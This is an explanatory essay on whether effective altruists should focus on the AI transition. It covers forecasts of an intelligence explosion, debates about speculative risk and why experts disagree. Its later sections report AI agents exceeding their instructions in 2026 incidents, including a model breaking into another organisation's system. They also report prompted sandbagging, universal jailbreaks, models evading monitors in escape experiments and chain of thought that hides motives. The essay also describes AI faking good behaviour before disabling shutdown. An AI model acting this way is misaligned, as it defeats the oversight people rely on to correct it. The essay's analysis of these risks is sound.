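Some researchers have widened their subject from loss of control to the whole AI transition because AI can be dangerous even when it does what its user wants. A cultist could use AI to design a virus, or a general could use it to overthrow a government. A researcher who studied only systems that escape human control would miss both dangers. These and other problems may arrive within a few years of each other during the transition.

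In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a detailed case for studying the whole AI transition. They reject an "all or nothing" view that they think is common among people who expect superhuman AI. On that view, if AI systems don't pursue the goals people intend, humanity loses control for good, and if they do, they solve the remaining problems.

### How a century could fit into a decade

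The argument begins with the supply of research labour. Human research effort worldwide grows by about 4% a year. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many copies of such a model each year.

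This makes little difference to science while AI does only a small share of the work. But if AI systems could do almost all the thinking that research requires, and together matched the output of the world's ten million or so human researchers, total research effort would from then on grow roughly as fast as AI's contribution. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably reach this point within two decades and could do so within a few years.

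More research effort does not bring proportionally more progress, because researchers duplicate each other's work and make the easy discoveries first. The paper uses a standard economic model that allows for both effects:

growth rate of technology = *α* × *S*^0.75 ÷ *A*^2.4

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and *α* is a constant. Because effort is raised to the power of 0.75, making progress ten times faster takes about 21.5 times the effort. Each advance also makes the next one harder, so effort must then grow by 40% a year to hold that pace. Over ten years that is another 29-fold increase. A century of progress in a decade therefore needs about 620 times the original effort (21.5 × 29).

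In the paper's conservative scenario, companies stop increasing the size of their training runs and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Even so, once AI research effort matches human effort, it grows fivefold each year, or almost ten-millionfold over a decade. Under the paper's model, this would produce more than 300 years' worth of progress at the usual rate.

Real progress would be slower, because much research has to wait for laboratory equipment or clinical trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase to 10,000-fold, which is still only a thousandth of what their conservative scenario provides. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, since these fields need few physical experiments. Recent results in mathematics fit that expectation, but they are a poor guide to progress in medicine or engineering.

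Much depends on how far waiting slows research. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a model in which extra researchers soon run out of useful work to do in parallel. Ten million times the effort makes progress only about 13 times faster, even before accounting for discoveries getting harder. They admit that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear on that model. They still think such a speed-up is more likely than not, but nobody has been able to test either model on anything like this scale.

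In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that philosophers who expect AI to improve itself rapidly far beyond human intelligence rely on growth assumptions they have not supported. MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds that self-improvement would keep accelerating. They note that the first successful office photocopier, in 1959, surely helped its makers develop the next one, but this did not lead to runaway improvement in photocopiers. Their conservative scenario leaves out self-improvement, so it avoids part of Thorstad's objection, but it still assumes that fast growth continues for ten years after AI matches human researchers.

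### Why speed is a problem in itself

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect trouble because people and institutions would not keep up with faster technology. If everything sped up equally, history would just happen faster. To illustrate, they imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The United States launches its atomic bomb project in October 1926 and bombs Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. This is like technology advancing at its normal pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

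Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Institutions have fixed schedules too. The US medicines regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law requires at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

Governments can shorten a notice period in an emergency, so some institutions might adapt faster than the thought experiment suggests. Slow institutions may also slow the technology down, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The danger is greatest where a few people can use a new technology before anyone else has agreed to it, as with weapons.

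### Which problems might arrive together?

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important problems and opportunities "grand challenges". The table lists some of these challenges, with reasons the two give for not leaving the work to a future superhuman AI.

| Challenge | Example | Why start early |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems fake good behaviour, then disable the means of stopping them | Nobody may be able to reverse it |
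| New weapons | Enough insect-sized killer drones for everyone on Earth would fit in one large hangar | Attackers may be ready before defenders |
| Power grabs | A dictator replaces soldiers who might refuse orders with loyal machines | The winner would control the AI that could have helped to restore democracy |
| Digital minds | Companies create huge numbers of AI systems that might be able to suffer | Early laws may last |
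| Space | One country takes most of the energy and minerals beyond Earth | Negotiators may soon agree new rules |
| Public reasoning | AI argues persuasively for false claims, or people stop listening to good arguments | The damage may come before AI can help to prevent it |

Some researchers expect the risk of a human power grab to come before the risk of an AI takeover, because an AI system needs less ability to seize power if willing humans are helping it. Some of the remedies are also available only before anyone wins the race to superhuman AI. The United States and China might each promise now to share power if they win, since each may prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of everything. The winner would no longer have that reason to share.

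Qureshi reaches a similar list by considering automation. When American banks introduced cash machines, the average city branch went from 21 tellers to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more, and the total number of tellers rose. Qureshi imagines a machine that could also manage the bank's computers, advise its customers and help set its strategy, all more cheaply than people could. The bank might then have no reason to employ anyone. If AI replaced human labour this widely, including in research, innovation would no longer depend on how fast people could work.

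Five worries follow in Qureshi's account:

- AI systems with goals of their own
- small groups with unprecedented power
- easier access to dangerous weapons
- a new population of beings whose welfare may matter
- conflict that the other four help to cause

80,000 Hours' longer list includes *gradual disempowerment*. In this scenario, people hand one task after another to AI because it does them better, until governments and companies no longer need human workers and have less reason to serve them. This can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. A company that refused to hand over tasks might lose its customers to one that did so.

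The moral status of digital minds is hard to determine, partly because AI companies have conflicting incentives. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that customers will want companions that seem to have feelings, while owners will find it convenient if their systems deny having any. A system's claims about its feelings would then be poor evidence either way. The answer also matters for safety, because AI systems with legal rights might have less reason to rebel but more power if they did.

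### What the wider view gains and loses

Studying the whole transition partly answers a newcomer who asks why anyone would pick this science-fiction scenario over the others. These researchers rely on a forecast about the pace of change, and several different scenarios could follow from it. Suppose five unrelated problems each have a 10% chance of ending in disaster (the figures are invented). The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If a critic shows that one of the five is impossible, the chance falls only to 34%.

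However, the problems are related, since most of them become much more likely if AI transforms society quickly. If the chance of that is 30%, and the five problems are serious only in that case, the chance of disaster drops to about 12%. On that assumption, a critic who refutes the forecast of rapid change also refutes the case for worrying about all five. Qureshi replies that some of the dangers, such as AI that helps someone make a pathogen, don't require such a transformation.

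The wider view is also harder to test. Researchers can run experiments to check whether AI systems resist being switched off, but almost any eventful decade would fit a prediction of widespread upheaval. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list even includes problems that nobody has imagined yet. Their claims about growth are easier to check, and they suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that the explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers.

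A broad forecast also gives people less guidance on what to do. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding complains that some altruists move too quickly from expecting AI to dominate the future to favouring technical safety research. A future "dominated by AI" could be run by software, by digital copies of human brains, or by people who gradually add machinery to their own brains. AI might hold as much power as an elected government does today, or far more. The change might take centuries. Vinding concludes that improving institutions, or saving money to spend once people know more, could be as useful as working on AI systems themselves.

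MacAskill and Moorhouse consider both slowing the intelligence explosion and starting it sooner, so that it is more spread out and people have longer to benefit from AI advice. They also note that putting all advanced AI development into a single project might reduce reckless competition but make a power grab easier. Someone convinced only that the transition matters would not know which of these proposals to support.

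### Does the transition make other work pointless?

Some people go further and say there is little point in working on anything except AI. One reason they give is that well-behaved superhuman AI will soon cure malaria and end factory farming anyway. This is sometimes a good reason to change plans. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that searching for new drugs by hand makes less sense if AI will soon do it much faster. But bed nets still benefit the children they protect this year, whatever happens in 2030.

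Many problems also persist for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. Effective HIV drugs already exist, but patients still depend on governments to pay for them. AI might invent cheap meat grown from cells, but the meat industry could also use AI to make factory farms more profitable, and a system that faithfully carried out its owners' wishes would help them do so. Malaria has no industry defending it, so AI is more likely to solve it without much help from campaigners.

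People who expect AI to kill everyone give a different reason for focusing only on loss of control, which is that nothing else will have mattered. The same could be said of nuclear war, yet few people think everyone should drop other work to prevent it. If the chance of extinction is 10%, work that would help only afterwards keeps about 90% of its expected value. Only someone nearly certain of disaster can dismiss that work, and work that helps sooner loses even less of its value.

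A field that stops work for several years loses its experienced staff, which is a reason not to save money and wait, even if AI could change the world unpredictably. That uncertainty affects AI research as well. Confident forecasts of total change have also failed before. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end in human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. Nuclear weapons did change warfare, but ordinary diplomacy and conventional armies still mattered.

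These replies show that other work keeps much of its value, but not that it is as valuable as work on AI, which could still do more good even if AI never made malaria nets useless. Which does more good depends on the estimates of probability and tractability discussed earlier, and the arrival of AI does not settle the question.

A more modest conclusion is that people in every field should take AI into account. The essay *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* recommends this but rejects the idea that everyone should work on AI safety. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, similarly prefers to think of AI as a set of predictions that affect most causes. For instance, someone who works on global poverty could study how to ensure that poor countries share in the wealth AI creates.

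### Why believers need not all work on the same thing

Diminishing returns are one reason to divide the work, even for people who accept the whole argument. With the logarithmic returns described earlier, an extra person's contribution is proportional to the problem's importance divided by the number of people already working on it. Suppose loss of control is ten times as important as power grabs, but 2,000 people work on it and only 100 work on power grabs. One more person would then do twice as much good working on power grabs as on loss of control.

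The result depends heavily on how much more important loss of control is than the other problems. If it is a hundred times as important, the extra person does five times as much good working on it. MacAskill accepts that his case for spreading effort across problems may seem very weak to anyone who thinks an AI takeover is highly likely.

MacAskill would like about 15% of effective altruists to work mainly on problems outside the movement's established causes, rising to 30% or more over time. The established causes are AI safety, pandemics, animal welfare and global health, and the newer ones include power grabs and space law. Technical safety researchers at some companies can start on around $1 million a year, including shares, so people already go into that work for ordinary career reasons. But few organisations could hire people to work on the newer causes, and he expects most interested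 people to do other jobs until that changes. He also has a stake in this, since he and Moorhouse present their paper as an agenda for Forethought, the research group that published it.

People's skills also differ. A good treaty lawyer may achieve more working on arms control than retraining as a mediocre programmer. Qureshi recommends AI work to readers who can find a role that suits them well, and does not want everyone else to leave their current work.

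Another reason is that people are unsure what matters most. Someone who expects the AI transition may still doubt whether protecting future generations matters more than relieving suffering now, or how much animals count. Qureshi accepts that someone trying to prevent as much present suffering as possible would probably work on factory farming rather than AI. A community can hedge by supporting work that is valuable on each of these views. One person cannot easily split a career this way, and does not need to if others do the work that the remaining views favor.

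People who focus on AI also acknowledge that their forecast is uncertain. MacAskill sees a reasonable chance that AI will not surpass humans within ten years, and he plans to reconsider his focus after about five years. 80,000 Hours calls its concentration on AI "a significant bet".

### What about present politics and the environment?

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp for the campaigning organisation AlgorithmWatch, criticises MacAskill and Moorhouse by name. Müller and Spielkamp object that such writers treat superhuman AI as inevitable. They argue that the public then discusses how to cope with it instead of deciding which kinds of AI it wants, who should build them and under what limits. They also accuse MacAskill and Moorhouse of ignoring ecological risks such as the heavy energy use of data centres.

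Part of this criticism does not apply to the paper. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they cannot be sure an intelligence explosion will happen, and they forecast a century of progress in a decade only if companies keep scaling AI and nobody agrees to slow down. They also warn that an industrial boom could bring intense resource extraction and environmental destruction. As an extreme case, if fusion plants produced half as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight, the waste heat alone would warm the planet by about 25°C. But Müller and Spielkamp are right that the paper offers little on the environmental cost of today's data centres. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the centres' demand for electricity mainly as a limit on how fast AI can grow.

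Müller and Spielkamp also suspect that people who calculate risks favour short, simple routes to disaster. They sketch a longer one, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, governments lose the ability to cooperate, and the world then fails to deal with some grave threat. A researcher who studies only loss of control could easily overlook this route, but it fits well into the study of the whole transition, which already includes power grabs and the decay of public debate. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres spread across democratic countries, and they urge voters, journalists and AI companies' staff to put pressure on the companies.

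This is a fairly good answer to the charge that the argument leaves politics out, but it deals less well with who gets to decide. MacAskill and Moorhouse's first suggestion for avoiding chaotic progress is for the leading country, such as the United States with its allies, to build up a large lead. Much of their other advice is about putting responsible people in charge of a technology that the public may never have voted for. Müller and Spielkamp want affected communities to have a say much earlier, for example when a company plans a data centre that would use local water.

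## Do the dangers that are hardest to check look the worst?

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord ranks AI first among existential risks but calls it "the most speculative case for a major risk" in the book. He also ranks unforeseen dangers high, and he places nuclear war and climate change, which scientists understand far better, well below both. Garfinkel (2022), in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, argues that a ranking like this may largely reflect how hard each danger is to study.

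Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, does not dismiss the danger. But in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he said he wanted much better analysis of the arguments before he would feel comfortable urging people to switch from other useful work to AI.

### Two slot machines

A few proposed disasters sound plausible enough at first that a sensible person might give each a 10% chance of being a real threat to human survival. If the person could then study one of them properly, the worry would have about a 90% chance of fading. So people tend to stay roughly as worried as they began about the dangers they can't study, even as their worry about the others fades.

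Climate scientists can test their models, study how past temperature changes affected living things, and use precise concepts such as sea level. In 2022, people studying misaligned AI had abstract arguments built on vague words such as "objectives", loose analogies, experiments on systems that would probably differ from future ones, and a single precedent, the evolution of human intelligence. Garfinkel writes that even if AI posed very little danger, it is hard to see how anyone could have become confident of that.

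He illustrates the point with two slot machines. Each either always pays or never pays, and the player starts out thinking each has a 10% chance of being the kind that pays. The player never sees the winnings, so they learn nothing by pulling the lever. Only one machine has a model number, which the player can use to ask the manufacturer which kind it is.

| Labelled machine pays? | Blank machine pays? | Chance | Machine the player ends up using | Result |
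|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 81% | Blank | Wasted effort |
| No | Yes | 9% | Blank | Prize |
| Yes | Yes or no | 10% | Labelled | Prize |

Nine times out of ten, the player learns that the labelled machine is worthless and should move to the blank one, which still has a 10% chance of paying out. That chance is worth taking as long as the prize is more than ten times the cost of playing. But the blank machine will most likely be worthless too, so anyone who later learns the truth will probably think the player wasted the effort, even though the choice was right given what the player knew. Garfinkel thinks people could likewise be right to concentrate on AI now and still look too worried to better-informed observers in the future.

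The 10% estimate could still have been right. Research on the labelled machine lowers the estimate to zero nine times out of ten and raises it to 100% the other time, so the average is still 10%. A person who expects their estimate to fall on average, and not just in most cases, should lower it now.

One commenter asked why the player would choose a blank machine, since a big enough room should contain a machine that is both labelled and sure to pay. That depends on how many labelled machines there are. With five, the chance that none pays is 0.9⁵, or 59%, but with thirty it is only 4%. Garfinkel replied that very few dangers sound, on first hearing, capable of ending humanity. His tentative list was nuclear war, misaligned AI, pandemics, nanotechnology, climate change, and overpopulation or resource depletion.

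That list fits the model imperfectly. Nuclear war still looks dangerous after decades of study, and some biologists worry more about engineered pandemics as they learn more about them. The same commenter suggested that another reason the remaining dangers are uncertain is that people stop doing things they know to be dangerous, as the scientists who gave up on mirror bacteria did. AI development continues partly because nobody has proved that it is dangerous.

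In Garfinkel's model, playing a machine is separate from investigating it. A player stuck with the blank machine would greatly value a way to identify it, because the answer would either free the player to leave or remove any doubt about staying. For AI, this is a reason to fund experiments that could show the danger is small, as well as work that assumes it is large.

Garfinkel says his argument doesn't apply well to people who find the existing case for AI catastrophe close to decisive, because they don't think of AI as a blank machine.

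### How worried should a newcomer be at the start?

If evidence can change people's estimates of a risk only a little, their final estimates will be close to their initial ones. Garfinkel notes that some worried people ask how the world would look different if AI were *not* going to kill everyone. That question makes sense only to someone who starts with a high estimate and wants evidence to lower it. Garfinkel wants arguments for raising an estimate that starts low.

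A commenter in the thread thought even 10% was too high. Many ideas had made this commenter think "hmm, maybe", and about 99% of them would later seem implausible. Suppose the estimate falls to 1% for each of those ideas and rises to certainty for the rest. The average is then

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 2%

so the starting estimate should be no higher than about 2%. Someone else replied that small changes to the assumptions restore Garfinkel's figure. If one idea in ten turns out to be real, for instance, the average is about 11%.

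Garfinkel and the commenter disagree mainly about which group of ideas AI belongs to. Garfinkel reserves 10% for the handful of most plausible dangers and would give less than 1% to a danger such as the collapse of honeybee populations. The commenter was counting a much larger set of alarming ideas, but conceded that a danger could reach 10% if many people had thought hard about it and were still worried. AI fits that description fairly well, although the estimate then depends on who chose to think hard about AI.

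People may also overestimate small chances because of how they write them down. The forum post *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* points out that people usually express probabilities as percentages, so a figure with thirty zeros after the decimal point looks absurd even if it is correct, yet they use powers of ten for the number of future lives at stake. This is a fair warning about amateurs' guesses, but it applies less to superforecasters, who have practice with small probabilities and still put the danger from AI well above negligible.

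Some writers think a much smaller starting estimate is enough. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that a reasonable person must allow at least a 1% chance of superhuman AI within five years, and cannot be confident that humanity would long survive it. An objector in the discussion of *The basic argument for AI safety* replies that such AI could arrive in any of very many decades, so the chance for any one decade is very small. That would be a sensible starting point if this decade were like the others, but the investment in AI and its recent progress make it different.

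A single percentage can also hide how much of an estimate is ignorance. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die whose faces are only partly known. One face definitely has a star, and three more might have one. The chance of rolling a star is then at least 1 in 6 and could be as high as 4 in 6. CSET would report both figures, calling them "belief" and "plausibility" respectively. For AI, the gap would be very wide. The range is a more honest description than "10%", but someone with only one career must still decide how much weight to give each end.

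Another commenter on Garfinkel's post thought he had overlooked the best evidence, the power of the technology itself. If people will plausibly build systems more powerful than humans within a century, this commenter would consider a starting estimate of 50% for the chance of an existential catastrophe once such systems exist. A technology's power is good evidence that it will change a great deal but, as electricity shows, poor evidence that the change will be a disaster. AI may differ because the systems might use the power themselves. But Grace and other critics dispute whether they would use it against people, so the commenter's 50% assumes much of what the argument needs to prove.

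### A false alarm and a false reassurance

Garfinkel uses overpopulation as his example of a danger that faded. In the 1960s and 1970s, many serious people feared that population growth would soon exhaust the world's food and resources. In his 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Garfinkel thinks a newcomer who noticed how many experts were worried might reasonably have given overpopulation a 10% chance of being a major risk.

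Famines in the 1970s were far smaller than Ehrlich predicted. Farmers adopted more productive crops, birth rates fell, and the world now feeds more than 8 billion people, compared with about 3.5 billion in 1968. Anyone could check the danger of overpopulation by following harvests and birth rates from year to year.

The episode also shows that acting on a false alarm can do harm, which the model leaves out because a player who picks the wrong machine loses only time and money. Fear of overpopulation helped justify India's sterilisation campaign in the mid-1970s, when officials sterilised millions of people, many of them under pressure. A false alarm about AI could also do harm, for example if a government used it as an excuse to take control of the technology. Technical research on how to make AI systems obey instructions carries much less of this risk than emergency powers do.

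Nuclear chain reactions are the opposite case. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most famous nuclear physicist of his day, called the idea of getting useful power from splitting atoms "moonshine", which was a fair judgement of the methods he knew. Leo Szilard, a younger physicist, read about the remark and soon worked out that a reaction might sustain itself if each split atom released particles that split others.

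After the discovery of fission, Szilard wanted his colleagues to take the possibility of a bomb seriously. Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility. According to Szilard's account, their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said about 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if people may die of it.

Physicists could check this danger as well. Within weeks, experiments in New York and Paris showed that splitting uranium released enough particles to make a chain reaction plausible. Even so, *Scientific American* ran an article in May 1940 headlined "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen". Fermi himself led the team that produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction in 1942.

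These two cases show that study can greatly raise or lower an estimate of danger, and that an expert's early judgment that a danger is remote may be unreliable before anyone has done the experiment. They cannot show how often alarms turn out to be justified, because people remember them for their striking outcomes.

### What happened when AI became easier to study?

When Garfinkel wrote in 2022, much of the relevant experimental evidence came from systems that played video games. Companies now give AI agents long tasks and access to computers, so researchers can look directly for deception and disobedience. If AI risk were a typical false alarm, this research would probably have reduced the worry by now.

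The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, contains some of the most reassuring results. The institute, a British government body, had tested more than 30 advanced AI systems. Its staff looked for "universal jailbreaks", general ways round a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the search took minutes for one generation of models and several hours for a later one, an improvement of roughly 40 times. Staff still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The search time also measures resistance to deliberate misuse, so it is only indirect evidence about how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it.

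The institute's results on deception were more relevant to the question. Models could sometimes deliberately do badly on a test when researchers prompted them to. But the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) notes that the institute had no evidence yet of models spontaneously trying to do this or to copy themselves. An experiment in which researchers ask for deception shows that a model can deceive, but not that it is inclined to. At the end of 2025 a sceptic could fairly say that the most worrying behaviour appeared mainly when people set out to produce it.

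That became harder to say in July 2026, when OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model that the company had trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited use inside the company, staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended access. It then used the failures to design new tests and improve the model's behaviour.

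*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news article on US Rep. Lieu's website, reports that systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all been involved in security incidents by August. Meta said that a model still in development had broken into another organisation's system after an outside testing company set up a test incorrectly.

In September OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. The evaluation group Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried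 and failed to hack a Department of Education website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. The incidents did not appear to have disclosed any private information.

It was OpenAI's second pause in three months. The earlier one followed a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Training resumed on 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

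As evidence that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, these incidents are much better than a staged test because they happened during real work. They also make the results of 2025 less reassuring, since OpenAI's own tests had missed some of the failures. But they are poor evidence that AI systems have lasting aims of their own. An agent that posts public data in the wrong place may simply be overdoing its task, and a human mistake contributed to the Meta incident.

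OpenAI's response can support either side. Its staff noticed the failures, stopped and made changes before anything catastrophic happened, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But OpenAI decided when to stop and when it was safe to resume, and it expects to have to pause again.

The latest findings suggest that AI agents may be getting harder to monitor. Companies often use a second AI model as a monitor, which reads an agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before acting. In May 2026, the AI Security Institute warned that this kind of oversight was likely to get harder. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the institute, reported that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected. For example, models increasingly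 solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read.

In some of the institute's experiments, researchers told models to escape from deliberately weak simulated environments. Recent models got past a monitor that had access only to their actions more often than older ones did. The experiments were artificial, because the models had been instructed to escape and a real company might have stronger defences. Still, the institute had made its prediction months before, so the result is better evidence than a pattern noticed afterwards.

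A model's written chain of thought can also mislead. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, including work at Anthropic, which found that the chain of thought does not always reflect the model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in the chain of thought. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff must pause a model's training or testing unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert from the monitoring system is false.

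Poor monitoring makes good results less informative. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 10% chance of having hidden harmful aims, and that a test never flags a harmless model. If the test catches 90% of harmful models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If it catches only 30%, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 7%. AI has become easier to study because there is more behaviour to observe, but it could become harder to study again if systems get better at hiding what matters.

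So far, research has neither reduced the worry about AI, as it did with overpopulation, nor produced evidence as conclusive as the uranium experiments. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the field, says that estimates of existential risk still rely heavily on theory and expert judgement, and that there is no standard method for calculating them.

### Why do informed people still disagree?

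Sceptics may not have read the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this with a survey of people who work on AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

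The answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, with no goals of its own and an off switch that would always work. Others saw future AI as an agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, so some sceptics still think researchers should be concerned about these risks.

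Many respondents did not know the basic ideas of AI safety. Only 21% had at least a fair knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals would all tend to seek certain things, such as their own survival. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", or ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

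Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but the evidence for this is weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of only 0.23 with rejecting the view that the risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. The response rate was about 10%, so the sample may overrepresent people interested in the subject.

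Field's own experiment also counts against the explanation. Each participant read one of four short texts: three warnings about technology and an ordinary magazine article on AI. None of the texts changed opinions much. Reading for less than five minutes is a mild treatment, but a much longer treatment had little more effect.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, summarises the project's report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The worried participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. Over eight weeks the two groups read, debated and looked for questions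 whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
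| Extinction or another severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups does not show how divided experts are in general. It is more informative that the groups' estimates barely moved. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain why they still disagreed. Even the worried group's drop from 25% to 20% was not all due to the debate, since three of the six members who lowered their estimates credited the greater attention that governments and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

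The two groups largely agreed that very capable AI would arrive this century. They disagreed about how soon it would then far surpass people in every field, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI from Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts such disputes into questions of definition, fact, cause and morality. Most of the two groups' disagreements were about cause.

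The sceptics also assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

One of the best questions the groups found was whether METR or a similar organisation would report by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points on average. The incidents of 2026 are a milder form of the real-world evidence the sceptics asked for.

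The gap is hard to close because the starting estimates are so far apart. Suppose everyone agrees that a certain incident is twice as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. If the incident happens, someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 20% should raise it to 33%, and someone who put it at 0.12% should raise it to 0.24%. Both would be reasoning correctly, but the gap between them in percentage points would grow. To move the sceptic to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

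The disagreement matters less for policy than one might expect from these figures. Several sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity than to a 25% chance. The disagreement matters more to someone using such estimates to decide whether to focus on AI or another danger.

Another of the most informative questions was whether participants' own peers would change their minds about AI by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people take it as a sign of surprising new evidence when someone they trust changes their mind. They allow that people may also be partly deferring to friends and colleagues, which the study could not separate from learning.

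## How far do community, funding and self-interest explain the focus?

Deference to friends and colleagues is a particular worry in this field because many of its leading members have known one another for decades, and some have employed or funded one another.

### From a mailing list to the AI companies

In the early 1990s, followers of the philosopher Max More started an email list for *extropians*, who hoped that technology would let people live indefinitely, become more intelligent and settle space. Extropianism is a branch of *transhumanism*, the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind. Subscribers argued about nanotechnology, freezing the dead and machines smarter than people. By the mid-1990s, they included Nick Bostrom, then a student, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager.

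In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with money from two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. At first he wanted to build superhuman AI as quickly as possible. Within a few years he came to think that such a machine could kill everyone unless its makers first worked out how to give it the right goals, and the institute turned to that problem. It renamed itself MIRI in 2013.

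Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The institute sponsored a blog on errors of reasoning, where Yudkowsky wrote almost daily, and in 2009 his posts became the core of LessWrong, a forum whose members call themselves rationalists. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many of today's prominent safety researchers say his writings, including a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, helped them decide to join the field.

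Effective altruism also began partly in Oxford. In 2009 Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which asks people to give a tenth of their income to effective charities. The movement focused mostly on global poverty until Bostrom's colleagues persuaded some of its leaders to worry about extinction.

The same donors often paid both for warnings about superhuman AI and for attempts to build it. Peter Thiel, an early funder of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, met the founders of DeepMind through its annual conference and invested in their company. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave money to MIRI and invested in DeepMind and later in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Dario Amodei was one of the three friends who had advised Holden Karnofsky on AI timing in 2016. He later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela, who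 is married to Karnofsky.

Many newcomers now enter the field through university clubs and training programmes. Applications to one programme, MATS, which pairs beginners with experienced researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years. Transformer reports that the programme is almost as hard to get into as Harvard. Donors close to effective altruism pay for much of this training.

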